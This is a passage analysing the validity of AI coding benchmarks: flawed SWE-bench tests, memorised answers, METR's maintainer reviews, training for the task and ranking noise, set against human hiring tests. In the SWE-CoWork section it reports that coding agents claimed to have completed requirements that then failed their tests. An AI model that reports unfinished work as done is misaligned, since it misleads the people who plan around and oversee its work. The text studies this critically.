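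For most purposes, the original scores were a good guide to the scores after the change. The correlation between the two columns is 0.98 across the seven models, but only about 0.5 among the four that started within two points of one another. This is range restriction again, and a buyer choosing between those four would learn little from the original benchmark about which handles ordinary requests best. The 0.5 is very uncertain, though, because it is based on only four models.

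Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models while removing one kind of information at a time. The casual tone made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, removing incidental details, the description of the user's system and the steps for reproducing the bug lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the sentence about what the program should have done lowered them by another 8.0. For feature requests, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature, which raised scores by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one of the four models.

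One of the paper's examples, the request "this crashes on empty input—fix it", shows why the desired behavior matters so much. The program could return an empty result or show an error message, and either might be sensible, but the hidden tests may accept only one. So part of the 8-point drop probably comes from models choosing a different reasonable fix, which is weak evidence of their engineering skill. A good engineer would ask the user, but the models couldn't. The drop therefore shows how much a SWE-bench score depends on well-written issues, but not how well the same models would do with a user who answers questions.

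The seven models did not include the strongest ones at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Stronger models may be better at inferring what the user wants from the surrounding code, so the 6.4-point result may not apply to them.

In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user edited the code while the model was working on it. This lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that nine models resolved by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Some models kept code that conflicted with the user's edit, and others replaced it without carefully rechecking the codebase. People working on the same files often face such conflicts, but in ordinary benchmarks nobody else edits the code while the model works.

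### The same information in several messages

Kim and colleagues took information away, whereas Slinko, Golubev and Titov kept it and changed when the model received it. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* is their October 2026 study at JetBrains, which makes programming software.

The study began with 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in JetBrains programs. About half the sessions contained a single message from the user, and a third contained three or more. Bug fixes and new features made up about 45% of the requests, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Users also asked the agent to explain code, plan or review a change, run a command or answer a general programming question, and they often switched between these within a session. An AI model sorted the messages by type. When three models labeled the same sample, any two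 agreed on about 76% of the messages, so the shares are approximate, but the difference from the benchmark is too large for labeling errors to explain.

Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro task descriptions into three sequential messages. Four models attempted each task three times with the full description and three times with the split one. Splitting roughly doubled the cost of an attempt. The share of tasks resolved rose for some models and fell for others, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between identical runs. Slinko and colleagues ran no significance tests, so a small effect could still exist.

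Together with the RealSWE results, this suggests that a missing requirement hurts a model's performance more than a late one. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks. A buyer who looked only at the share of tasks resolved would see no difference between the two ways of working, although one costs twice as much.

The researchers wrote all the messages in advance, so the simulated user never reacted to what the model did. Slinko and colleagues also looked at three public collections of coding sessions and found a different mix of requests in each. They conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark makers should choose a group of users and match their habits. Employers face the same limit with work-sample tests, since a realistic sample of one engineering job can be a poor sample of another.

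### Maintainers as graders

The SWE-bench grader runs tests, but a project's maintainers read a pull request before they accept it. In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of the grader's and maintainers' judgments of the same patches. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

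METR put the patches on a private GitHub copy of each project and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would. Maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and had to give the main reason for a rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, although they might sometimes have guessed from the style. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks because the code was too old, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

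In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue, and correcting for such cases hardly changed the results.

#### Adjusting for strict or inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches without knowing which patches were gold. They accepted 68%, although the projects had originally merged all of them. On average they rated a gold patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections must have been over minor issues on which maintainers can disagree. An employer who has one engineer accept or reject each take-home submission has reason to expect similar disagreement.

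METR treats 68% as the rate at which these reviewers accept good patches, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test-based score needs no adjustment, because all the gold patches pass the tests.

After the adjustment, the models' test-based scores were 24.2 percentage points higher on average than their scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. If A is the average test-based score and M the average share of patches the maintainers accepted, then

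A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2.

Solving these gives A as about 58% and M as about 23%, and the adjustment raises M to 33%. So for every ten tasks these models resolved according to the benchmark, the maintainers would have accepted patches for about four, or about six if they had been as lenient as the original reviewers.

The standard error understates the uncertainty because METR did not allow for chance in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. The long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The adjusted gap also varied widely by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects higher standards in the project or just in that maintainer. Even the smallest of these gaps is well above zero, so the direction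 of the result is much more certain than its size.

#### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality (such as wordy code or code that ignores the project's conventions), for breaking other code and for failing to fix the problem. SWE-bench wasn't designed to measure code quality, so the rejections for poor quality come from construct underrepresentation. When a maintainer finds that a patch doesn't fix the problem, the tests have missed a failure they were supposed to catch. Auditors have since found this fault in many benchmark tasks.

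The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed and still didn't work. Claude Opus 4 gained little in accepted patches. Its progress was mostly on tasks where the older model's patch had failed the tests and its own passed but was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. A buyer who compared only test scores would have missed these differences, which matter because a team can tidy a working patch more easily than it can find a hidden bug.

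METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are unreliable because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take people similar amounts of time, but a forecaster using the first figure would have expected much more from the model than one using the second.

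#### Whether the gap is growing

The models' adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores. If that continued, benchmark scores would become a steadily worse measure of progress in usable code. But the standard error is 5.5, so a difference this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on the benchmark when it was released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time. METR calls the evidence weak, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

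Each model had one attempt and no chance to revise after a maintainer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise a patch with reviewers until it is ready. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and conventions. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was several generations behind the leading models by late 2026. The 24 points describe first drafts by models from mid-2024 to late 2025, so subtracting them from a current model's score would not be valid.

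### When every part has to work

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, changes both the conditions and the scoring. It puts AI agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that an assignment starts with a note of a little over 200 words and that the important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent has to ask for them, settle contradictions, write the code, test it and hand it over. Private tests then check the result.

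Lei and colleagues tried 11 models on 101 assignments from real projects. The two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes. But GPT-6 Astra fully completed only eight assignments, and Claude Opus 5.5 only seven.

The scoring rule alone can produce much of that difference. Suppose an assignment has *n* requirements and the model meets each one independently with probability *p*. It then completes the assignment with probability *p*ⁿ, which falls quickly as requirements are added.

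| Requirements per assignment | Completed if the model meets 63% of requirements | Completed if it meets 79% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% |
| 3 | 25% | 49% |
| 5 | 10% | 31% |
| 6 | 6% | 24% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |

If each assignment has five or six independent requirements, a model that meets 63% of requirements would complete between 6% and 10% of assignments, close to what Lei and colleagues observed. So the two headline figures are compatible, and neither is the model's "real" ability.

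The last column matters because of a second experiment, in which Lei and colleagues gave the models all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, each passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, which would take GPT-6 Astra to about 79%. If its failures had been independent, it should then have completed roughly a quarter to a third of the assignments, but its completion rate did not change. The extra information helped with some requirements, but most assignments probably contained at least one that the model failed to meet even when it knew about it, so remembering more of what colleagues said would not be enough to finish them.

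Records of the agents' actions support this. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when someone put off answering. Agents also left work unfinished after learning what was needed, and 31% of the requirements they reported as completed failed their tests. These false reports would worry an employer more than the unfinished work, since a manager can plan around a missing feature only if they know it is missing.

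*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) shows the same contrast without the simulated office. Practicing engineers wrote 100 requests for large changes to unfamiliar codebases. The grader gives partial credit but also enforces some of the conditions a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but on 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. That standard is strict, since a model with a 70% chance of completely solving a task would succeed in all five runs only 17% of the time. Pigott also selected the tasks because they were hard for current models, so the scores don't measure the share of ordinary engineering work that models can do.

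Whether to require full completion or give partial credit depends on what happens to the unfinished work. Full completion is the right measure if a company wants to send an agent's changes straight to customers, because a payment page that charges the card but doesn't record the order is a failure. If an engineer will take over, partial credit is more informative, because an almost complete patch may save hours. Employers make the same choice when they score a take-home test. With a cycle count, candidates get credit for every improvement, while with a pass mark, someone who just missed it gets the same result as someone who wrote nothing.

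### Testing developers who use AI

When an engineer takes over from a model, the result also depends on the engineer. In 2025 METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models at the time could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

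The two results are easier to reconcile with some arithmetic. Suppose a developer can do a task alone in *T* minutes. With AI, the developer first spends *c* minutes explaining the task, waiting and checking the answer. The model's patch is good enough with probability *p*, and otherwise the developer starts again alone. The expected time with AI is then

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

which is shorter than *T* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*.

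If the task takes 60 minutes alone and dealing with the model takes 30, a model that succeeds 45% of the time makes the developer slightly slower, at 63 minutes. Someone new to the codebase might need 120 minutes alone, and the same model would cut that to 96. So a model can slow down a developer who knows the project well and still help a newcomer, with the same benchmark score in both cases.

The relevant *p* is also the chance that the developer will accept the patch, rather than the chance that it passes tests. If *p* fell from 45% to 26%, in line with METR's comparison of maintainers and tests, the experienced developer would need 74 minutes. METR thinks the maintainers' results make the slowdown slightly less surprising.

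The example is too pessimistic in some respects. A developer can often repair a flawed patch instead of starting again, or work on something else while the model runs. A model can also help without writing a patch, for example by explaining unfamiliar code, which the engineers in the JetBrains sessions often wanted. A model's unaided score might therefore be a poor guide to how much time it saves its users. A trial of assistance measures what a particular group of people gain from a tool on their own work. An employer needs to know this before buying the tool, but the result doesn't measure the model's ability, because it could change with different people or tasks.

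For the same reason, the 2025 result is weak evidence about current tools. Success rates have risen a great deal since then, and many developers have become better at working with AI. Their reliance on it also makes such trials harder to run, because a trial needs some work done without AI for comparison. Developers who dislike working that way may decline to take part or offer only tasks where they expect AI to help little, and the trial would then underestimate the benefit.

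## Audits of coding benchmarks: faulty tests, leaked answers and training for the task

An audit of a coding benchmark examines its tasks one at a time to find out whether the tests would accept a correct fix and reject a wrong one. Auditors can also check whether a model already knew the answer. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely used coding benchmarks and then withdrew its support for both.

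### Tests that reject correct fixes

In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, three experts to a task, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve. In 49 of them, the tests required a particular implementation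 that the task description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

One faulty task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before its solution is tested.

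Another example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed. If a task's tests were weak enough to accept a wrong patch, o3 would tend to pass them, and the task would not be among the 138.

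### Why METR found so few wrongly rejected fixes

The audit seems to conflict with METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which compared maintainers' judgments with test results. In that comparison, the grader had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues.

Much of the difference comes from how the tasks were chosen. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a model will keep failing a task if its tests are unfair. METR's 27 issues came from a pilot and a secondary check, and METR notes that it did not select the patches at random. The issues came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three did not include Pylint or SymPy.

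The two organizations also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct fix, while METR counted rejected patches that a maintainer would have accepted. A patch that fails an unfair test may still be wrong, or it may work but be too badly written for a maintainer to accept.

The models in METR's study failed about 42% of the tasks. If they failed all the faulty tasks, which make up 16% of the benchmark, those would account for about 39% of their failures, or ten or eleven of METR's 27 issues. Maintainers accepted only about 40% of the patches that passed the tests. Suppose half of the patches for the faulty tasks really worked, and maintainers accepted those at the same rate. By this rough calculation, they would have accepted patches for about two of the 27 issues. They accepted a patch for one, and chance could easily explain the difference.

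One half is a guess, but it shows that both findings can be true. Many tasks may have unfair tests even though fixing those tests would add few patches that a project would accept.

### Answers the models had already seen

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved 97% of the sound tasks. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months.

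One of the 31 came from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model's training data may not have contained the benchmark's answer, since Django's public release notes also describe the change.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns of conversation to get another model to reveal details that the other model could know only from training. For the strongest cases, a separate AI judge checked that GPT-5 had not told the other model too much.

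All three models that OpenAI questioned had memorized some task material. From a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the human fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. From only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the gold patch. OpenAI does not say how many tasks produced such results, so the examples show that contamination exists but not how common it is.

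Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how common leakage is. Human experts revealed each issue to a model a little at a time and watched for correct details they had not yet given it. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

The larger figure is harder to interpret because it includes cases where the model only named the right file or function. An experienced Django contributor could often do that for a bug they had never heard of. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which models named the right file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for code outside the benchmark. General skill may therefore explain much of the success at naming files. Pigott also cites a finding that leading models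 reproduce SWE-bench gold patches far more often than comparable code from elsewhere, which general skill is less likely to explain.

*Cross-Context Verification* also cites a 2024 analysis in which about a third of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments contained the solution. A model can copy a fix that a user suggested there without having memorized it, so such tasks test little more than reading and copying, for people as well as models.

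Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, also looked for contamination by checking whether leading systems did better on older tasks, and found no detectable effect. This is weak evidence against contamination because all the tasks were public by 2023, well before developers trained the leading models, so even the newest task had time to enter the training data.

### How much familiarity adds to a score

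A model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out, so counting memorized tasks does not show how many points memory adds to its score. Chen and colleagues addressed this by disguising the code that the models had to repair. They renamed files, functions and variables, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote some passages without changing what the code did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues but kept the same bugs and tests.

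| Model and tasks | Original code, % resolved | Disguised code, % resolved | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8 | 66.8 | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8 | 35.6 | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6 | 36.2 | −8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the most leakage | 56.7 | 42.3 | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3 | 17.3 | 0.0 |

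Rewording the issue alone made little or no difference, but renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested this way by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Chen and colleagues analyzed the actions of two models, which spent more than 80% of their extra steps searching and reading the code or running small experiments on it. In one Django task, a model took 217 steps instead of 37 and produced the same patch. Familiar names seem to have helped the models find the right place in the code quickly.

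Disguising the code could also have made the tasks harder for anyone, since a good name explains what a function does. The last row of the table is meant to rule this out. GPT-5.4 mini could not have seen those 110 tasks in training, and its score stayed at 17.3%. But that is only 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its successes when the code was disguised. The same proportional loss here would be fewer than five tasks, which chance could have hidden. The row supports the explanation that models rely on memory, but a larger set of new tasks would make the case much stronger.

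Whether this familiarity is an unfair advantage depends on the buyer. A company that works on Django benefits from a model that knows Django well, as it would from an engineer who does. A bank with private code that no model has seen can't expect the same benefit, so the scores on the disguised code are probably the better guide for the bank.

*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect by removing tasks it identifies as contaminated. This lowered the scores of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%, or about nine points for a score of 77%. The loss was more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, and less than 10% on quicker ones. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, the top entries lost up to 55.9%. If the tool identifies contaminated tasks correctly, memory raises scores most on hard tasks, which are likely to impress buyers most.

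Some developers now check for contamination themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it looked for signs of memorization in three SWE-bench benchmarks and excluded the flagged tasks from its main scores. *SWE Atlas*, itself a coding benchmark, compared models' successful solutions with its own gold patches and found little overlap. Low overlap doesn't rule out contamination, because a model could remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

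### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. It then audited Pro, and in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that leading models' scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

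An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, using the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running the code where necessary, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all the tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither process examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks could be broken.

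As in the first audit, OpenAI found tests that required unstated details, and task descriptions that left out something the tests checked. Some descriptions pointed toward the wrong behavior. OpenAI also found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%.

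If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task gets 70 points from them. A score of 80.3% therefore includes at least 10.3 points from broken tasks, so the model passed at least about a third of them. A model that solved only 90% of the sound tasks would have needed 17.3 points from broken ones, which means passing 58% of them.

Tests with low coverage can explain only part of this. By the engineers' count, sound tasks are worth at most 65.9 points and tasks with low coverage another 9.4, so the remaining 5.0 points must come from tasks with some other fault. By the agents' count, the remainder is 3.6 points. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the conventions of the surrounding code, as a good new employee might. It can also remember the requirement from training, and the score doesn't show which happened.

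Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so subtracting a fixed number of points will not correct it. It is better to rescore every model on only the sound tasks. Outsiders can't do that from OpenAI's audits because OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks had failed, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include a record of its audits and a second score on any cleaner subset.

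The difference could affect which model a buyer chooses. Liu and colleagues cite another audit, in which an automated check found quality problems in more than a quarter of tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the rankings.

### What benchmarks claim to measure

Even with fair tests and no leaks, a benchmark may not measure what its users think it does. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark articles. About 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures the intended ability, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

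These percentages are approximate, since the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same article. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, and only about 6% of the benchmarks concerned code generation. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined newer benchmarks, namely the nine coding benchmarks that appeared in reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the leading models of October 2026.

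Berndt and colleagues had too little information to classify one of the nine benchmarks. Only two of the other eight had an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure, so the researchers inferred it for the rest. For SWE-Bench Pro they chose "software development capability", based on a sentence about the complexity of real-world development. But Pro measures only whether a model can change a codebase to match a description and pass the tests. Seven of the eight benchmarks used a pass rate as the main score or one of several.

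Berndt and colleagues object to treating a pass rate as a measure of software engineering in general. They point out that passing tests doesn't show whether a model can understand requirements, design a system, review someone else's code or maintain a program over time. Much the same omissions appeared in the comparison of hiring tests and SWE-bench at the start. The researchers do not call any of the benchmarks invalid, and they did not check systematically how the benchmarks had been validated.

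Some newer benchmarks fix part of the problem. DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, and its tests check what the program does instead of how it is written, which should prevent faults like the one in the Pylint task. In FrontierCode, project maintainers write the tasks and set the criteria, and a patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. But the older benchmarks remain in use. The report on Claude Opus 5.5 included SWE-Bench Pro three months after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark.

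### Leaked questions and practice in hiring

Employers have dealt with leaked questions for much longer. Candidates share test questions in online forums, and companies sell practice software that copies real selection tests as closely as possible.

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of people who took cognitive ability tests more than once. Among 134,436 people, scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. If an employer sets a cutoff that 10% of first-time applicants pass, about 15% of equally able repeat test-takers would pass it.

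The gain was larger when people also had coaching, and when the second test was identical to the first. Taking an identical test again is the closest thing in these studies to seeing a leaked question. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) followed 4,726 candidates for police jobs who took the same tests up to three times. Scores rose on both the second and the third attempt.

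The effect on a coding puzzle could be much larger than 0.26 standard deviations, because a 45-minute interview may depend on one idea, which a candidate who has read the solution already knows. A cognitive test has many short questions, and a person who has taken it once will not remember them all.

Higher scores after practice may or may not reflect more ability. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) examined people who retook real selection tests. Their scores rose by half a standard deviation on a cognitive ability test and by a third of a standard deviation on a knowledge test. On the knowledge test, the second score predicted later academic performance better than the first, perhaps because people had studied the subject in between. But among people with the same passing score, those who reached it on the first attempt did better afterward than those who needed two.

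Employers rarely know who has practiced a coding interview question or how often, so they can't adjust for this. Auditors can question an AI model about every task in a benchmark. An interviewer can't do that with a candidate, but can change the story and names in a question while keeping the underlying problem, as Chen and colleagues did with code. This would show whether the candidate can recognize the problem in a new form.

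### Training for the task without the answers

A developer can also prepare a model for a type of question without using any of the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied this in 56 language models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 scored an average of 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

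The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, about 100,000 for the multiple-choice test and 600,000 for mathematics. Afterward, the newer models' lead was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. Older models had gained far more from the training, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training. When the researchers gave the extra training only to older models, it reproduced roughly the original gap.

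Leaked answers could not easily explain this. On two other benchmarks, the newer models did no better than older ones when the researchers scored whichever answer a model assigned the highest probability of following the question. When the researchers listed all the options and asked the models to pick one, the newer models did better on the same questions because they had improved at multiple choice.

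Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training for the task as cheating, and many employers would say the same about a candidate who practices interview problems. The researchers propose giving every model the same training before the test. Outsiders can do this only if the developer allows further training, and few buyers could afford to do it properly.

The study did not include coding benchmarks, where the results could be less discouraging. Skill at multiple choice has little use outside tests, but a model trained to fix thousands of bugs in public projects has practiced part of an engineer's job. Comparing two models' scores would still be misleading if one had been trained mostly on bug fixes and the other on a wider range of engineering work.

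### Whether rankings survive when scores fall

A buyer who only wants the better of two models may not care if both scores are too high. Good evidence from an earlier period of AI shows that rankings can stay accurate despite such errors. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image-recognition programs. Researchers had been using the same test pictures for years, and many people suspected them of fitting their programs to those pictures. The study built new test sets by following the original methods as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the order of the programs barely changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one, so the programs that scored highest on the old test lost the least.

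This result doesn't transfer directly to coding models. The picture programs learned from a separate set of training pictures, whereas a language model may have trained on the benchmark's tasks and answers. Some models may also have trained on more of them than others. A new test in the same format also wouldn't remove the effects of training for the task. If one model leads because it was trained on multiple-choice questions, it will lead on new multiple-choice questions too.

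The evidence suggests that large gaps between coding models remain when a benchmark is altered, but small ones often don't. In the experiment with disguised code, DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed far ahead of the two GPT models, while GPT-5.4 mini went from leading GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original code to trailing it by 0.6 on the disguised version. Rewriting the requests in RealSWE likewise reordered only models whose original scores were close.

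Contamination may distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between harnesses, the software used to run them. *BenchChecker* found that removing contaminated tasks from Multi-SWE-bench lowered the scores of entries using the same model in different harnesses by nearly the same proportion, with differences of at most 3.3 percentage points. Even a contaminated benchmark could therefore help someone choose a harness for a particular model, if the gap between the entries' scores was large enough.

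The ranking of the top entries on SWE-bench Verified may not be reliable. Liu and colleagues analyzed the July 2026 leaderboard, on which the two leading entries had each resolved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten entries had all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish between any of them.

To compare two entries, the researchers counted the tasks that only one of them had solved. Suppose there are 54 such tasks. If the entries were equally good, each would solve about 27 of them, and chance would seldom produce a split more uneven than about 35 to 19. A lead of fewer than about 16 tasks, or 3.2 points, could therefore easily be luck. Among the top thirty entries, the median gap between neighbors was one task, and none of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly. Liu and colleagues could sort the thirty into only two or three tiers.

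SWE-bench can still separate strong systems from weak ones. On the full benchmark, which has more than four times as many tasks and where the 24 entries scored from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same method found significant differences between 14 of 23 neighboring pairs.

Model rankings are least likely to hold when the kind of work changes. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared models' scores before their final stage of training with their scores on SWE-bench Verified after it. The early rankings on HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks of short programming exercises, had correlations of −0.39 and 0.09 with the later ranking. For a benchmark that involved completing code within a whole project, the correlation was 0.83. The models had more training between the two measurements, so the task was not the only difference. But all the early scores came from the same stage, and those from the whole-project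 benchmark predicted the later ranking far better.

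## The same test given to people and to AI models

Companies sometimes compare AI models with people by giving both the same test. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, matched the best two-hour result of any applicant on Anthropic's take-home test. If a person had earned that score, Anthropic would have had good reason to expect that they could also find faults in unfamiliar code and work on a hard problem for weeks. Whether it can expect the same of a model depends on a condition psychologists call measurement invariance.

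### When one score means two things

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if a given score means the same level of ability in both. Suppose a person's score is 50 + 10θ plus some noise, where θ is the person's ability in standard deviations above the average candidate. If practice with the format gives a model 20 extra points, its score is 70 + 10θ plus noise. A score of 80 then means an ability of 3 for a person but only 1 for the model. The test can still rank people against one another, and it can rank models that have had equal practice, but it overestimates the model's ability relative to a person's.

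The two groups may also acquire their skills in different ways. Suppose an employer uses hard optimization puzzles to find good debuggers. Among programmers, both skills grow from years of making real programs faster, so people who have one tend to have the other. If the correlation is 0.6, candidates who score two standard deviations above average on the puzzles will, on average, be about 1.2 standard deviations above average at debugging. A model may instead have learned from a huge number of short exercises that a computer could grade, few of which involved tracing a fault through someone else's code. Its skill at puzzles may be as real as the candidate's, but the correlation comes from the way people learn, so the employer can't use it to estimate how well the model debugs. The model could be better or much worse at debugging than the candidate.

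A test can also be valid for models but misleading about people. In Behroozi's experiment, students did much worse in front of an interviewer, but an audience probably makes little difference to a model. The same interview problem could therefore rank models by problem-solving skill but rank people partly by how nervous they get.

Results on individual tasks can show differences between test-takers with the same total. Under the Rasch model described earlier, a person whose skill is one unit above the difficulty of an easy task and one unit below that of a hard task has a 73% chance of solving the easy task and a 27% chance of solving the hard one, so they solve one of the two on average. An AI model with those chances reversed would also solve one on average, but no level of human skill would produce that pattern, so its total doesn't correspond to any point on the human scale.

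### OpenAI's interview questions

Some AI companies have turned their own hiring material into tests for models. OpenAI used 18 coding problems and 97 multiple-choice questions from its internal question bank for research engineer interviews. The *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, includes the results in a section on whether o1 could improve itself or act without human control.

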